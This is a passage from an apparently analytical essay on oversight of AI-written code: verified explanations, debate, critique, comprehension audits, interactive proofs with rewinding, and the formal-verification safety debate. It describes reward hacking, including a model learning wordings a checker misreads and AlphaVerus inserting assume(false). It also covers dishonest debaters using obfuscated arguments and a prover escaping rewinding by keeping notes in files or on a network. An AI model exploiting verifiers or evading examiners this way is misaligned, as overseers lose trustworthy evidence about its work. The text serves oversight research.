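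| "Returns the largest element, or 0 if every element is negative, and does not change the array" | All | The text describes the bug accurately |
| "Returns an integer and does not change the array" | All | Nothing about the bug |

Rewarding a model for the share of an explanation's claims that are proved correctly favours the second explanation over the first. But the third explanation scores as high and needs no loop invariants, so it would probably be easier for a model to learn. Rewarding the number of proved claims instead would encourage long lists of trivial claims.

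Trainers could add a reward for rejecting mutants, which the third explanation would rarely earn. A model could then score well by restating the code line by line, since a complete description rules out as many mutants as any explanation can. Trainers would therefore also have to limit the explanation's length, and require answers to a fixed list of questions so that the model could not avoid an awkward subject.

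If claimcheck supplied part of the reward, the model would also get far more attempts against it during training than it gets with a single explanation, and could learn which wordings claimcheck misreads. Trainers should therefore keep a second check that never affects the reward, such as human review of a random sample. If the reward rises but the sampled explanations don't improve, the model is exploiting claimcheck.

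The closest experiments reward something other than explanations, so they do not test whether a model rewarded for verified explanations would write ones that inform people better. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) studies training for verification itself, including in Dafny. Researchers have also trained "self-proving" models, which supply a proof with each answer. These experiments support the idea that a verifier can provide a useful training signal. A system can also exploit a verifier, as AlphaVerus did when it learned to add `assume(false)` after its filters were removed.

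### Debate, critique and comprehension audits

Other methods of oversight ask different things of people and apply to different claims.

| Method | What people have to do | Claims it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked explanation | Read labelled sentences and investigate flags | Behaviour that a formal semantics covers | Wrong translations and omissions |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI systems has the better argument | Anything a person can judge from the arguments | May fail if neither system is truthful |
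| Model critique | Decide whether each criticism is right | Any flaw that a model can point out | Finding no flaw is weak evidence |
| Comprehension audit | Explain their own work without help from AI | What the responsible people understand | Tests the people rather than the program |

In *debate*, two AI systems defend different answers, and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as highly efficient in theory, but only if one debater argues for the right answer. Another known problem is the *obfuscated argument*, which a dishonest debater makes so complicated that the opponent can't find the flaw.

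For the faulty `Max`, a debater could refute "returns its largest element" by pointing to the array [−4, −2], just as a verifier could. Debate may be more useful for checking that the formula means the same as the sentence, which no program proof covers. One system could defend the translation while the other looked for a case where the formula and the sentence differ. For the upper-bound formula that skipped position 0, the second system could offer the array [9, 2] with the result 2, which satisfies the formula but not the sentence.

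In *model critique*, an AI system lists possible flaws in another system's work. Critique can cover sentences about purpose, design and readability, which a verifier does not check. A person must still decide whether each criticism is right, and a critic that shares the author's blind spots will miss the same flaws.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, similar to an oral examination, for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and, at short notice, call in the people responsible for it. They must explain its design, how it behaves, how they made it and what they found. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have corrected the problem.

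Audits cover only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all pieces would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). Finding a single misunderstood program among thousands would take far more audits. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted the audits and consider their grading rules immature.

Someone who had read only a checked explanation would probably fail such an audit. "Returns its largest element" is a good basis for using `Max`, but it doesn't explain how the loop works, and the proposed standard requires a deep understanding of the implementation. Companies would have to decide whether whoever approves a program needs that understanding or only needs to know what it guarantees. Audits could also test whether people who rely on checked explanations understand as much as they think they do.

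All four methods examine work that already exists. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* that this is often too late for long tasks. Their system divides a request for a website into small choices before anyone writes code. Users select or rank options, or say that they don't know or don't care. With GPT-5 and simulated users, the resulting documents met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 48% when the coding tool Codex wrote them without asking questions. These documents could complement a checked explanation by giving the supervisor a separate record of what the program was supposed to do.

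### What interactive proofs add

A program proof can't settle a claim whose truth depends on many human judgements. In an *interactive proof*, a weak examiner questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Guan and colleagues apply this idea to long computations that repeatedly consult an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a person or an outside database. Their examiner uses only a small sample of the oracle's answers:

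1. The prover, which is an AI model, records the answer it claims the oracle would give at each point, together with the rest of the calculation.
2. The examiner reads a few parts of an encoded version of this record and checks that the calculation leads from the recorded answers to the claimed result.
3. The examiner selects some of the recorded answers at random and compares them with the oracle's real ones.

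This works only if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is 5% and the prover claims a wrong result, more than 5% of the recorded answers must be wrong. Checking 59 randomly chosen answers then finds at least one wrong answer more than 95% of the time, however long the computation is.

A dishonest prover could try to adapt its later answers to the earlier questions. The examiner prevents this by *rewinding* the prover. Once the record is fixed, the examiner saves the prover's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next, so the prover can't remember the other questions. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the examiner does not rewind, as an AI agent with access to files or a network might be able to do. Unlike debate, the method does not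 assume that any AI system is truthful.

In a preliminary experiment, a small program that recognizes handwritten digits served as the oracle in place of a human judge. The largest computation queried it about 67 million times. The examiner needed a median of about 76 answers, and on the largest computation it ran in an eighth of the time needed to repeat the calculation.

The robustness condition is a serious restriction for explanations. Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, and people would judge 90% of the pairs faithful. The claim "most pairs are faithful" is robust, because about 40% of the judgements would have to change to reverse it. But changing one judgement can reverse the claim "every pair is faithful", so that claim isn't robust. A supervisor who has to approve a particular program usually needs the second kind of claim. The protocol becomes useful when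 a long calculation combines the judgements, since for a simple count people could judge a random sample themselves.

The protocol also confirms the result of a computation on only one input, whereas the contract for `Max` covers every non-empty array. The two methods could still work together, with program proofs for claims about behaviour and interactive proofs for large calculations that depend on human judgement.

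### The dispute over formal verification for AI safety

Some researchers hope that formal proofs can protect people from advanced AI much more generally. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make this case in *Provably Safe Systems*. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification in that model.

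The optimists' best argument is that a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. An AI system may be more intelligent than its supervisors and hostile to them, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. Engineers can work around Rice's theorem by designing software to be easy to verify and rejecting anything that arrives without a proof. AI systems also reduce the effort of producing proofs. Projects from 2026 support this last point. In the verification of Signal's code, for example, people had to review only about 1% of the code base.

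Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that the most serious dangers from AI involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, which landed in 2021. They proved that the software was free of certain internal errors, but not that the spacecraft would land. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

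Proving that a new virus is harmless would be much harder, because it would require an accurate model of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson also expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with building models and writing specifications. The 2026 projects are consistent with that prediction too, since people still had to decide what to prove.

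A commenter on Dickson's article objects that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the researchers made. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer can't produce certain pathogens requires a list of them and a way to recognize their sequences, not a simulation of the human body. This reply is convincing for known dangers, but people still have to write the list, and they may leave out a sequence that nobody has recognized as dangerous.

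*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular property-based testing library, supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this isn't a substitute for other safety work. The talk gives two reasons for doubting broader guarantees. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. Adding a model of the world only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model is accurate.

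### Code, the world and motives

Much of this disagreement disappears when the two sides discuss the same kind of claim. Suppose an AI system writes the software for a hospital pump and explains it with these sentences:

| Sentence | Subject | What would have to support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The software never requests more than the maximum dose" | Code | A proof from the program's semantics |
| "The patient never receives more than the maximum dose" | The world | The same proof, plus evidence about the pump, the drug's concentration and how nurses use the device |
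| "I set this limit to protect the patient" | Motive | Evidence about the AI system itself |

The method can support the first sentence directly. It can help support the second by ruling out one cause of an overdose, but a faulty valve could still deliver too much even when the proof is valid.

No proof about the program can establish the third claim, which is about the AI system's motive. A system that wanted to protect patients and one that only wanted to pass inspection could write the same code, and a verifier would return the same results for both. To learn about the motive, people would have to study the system's behaviour in other situations or its internal workings.

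For some decisions, the author's motive matters less once the first sentence has been proved, because the software can't request more than the maximum dose whatever its author wanted. But the proof covers only that claim. Software that always requested exactly the maximum dose would satisfy it and could still harm a patient who needed much less.
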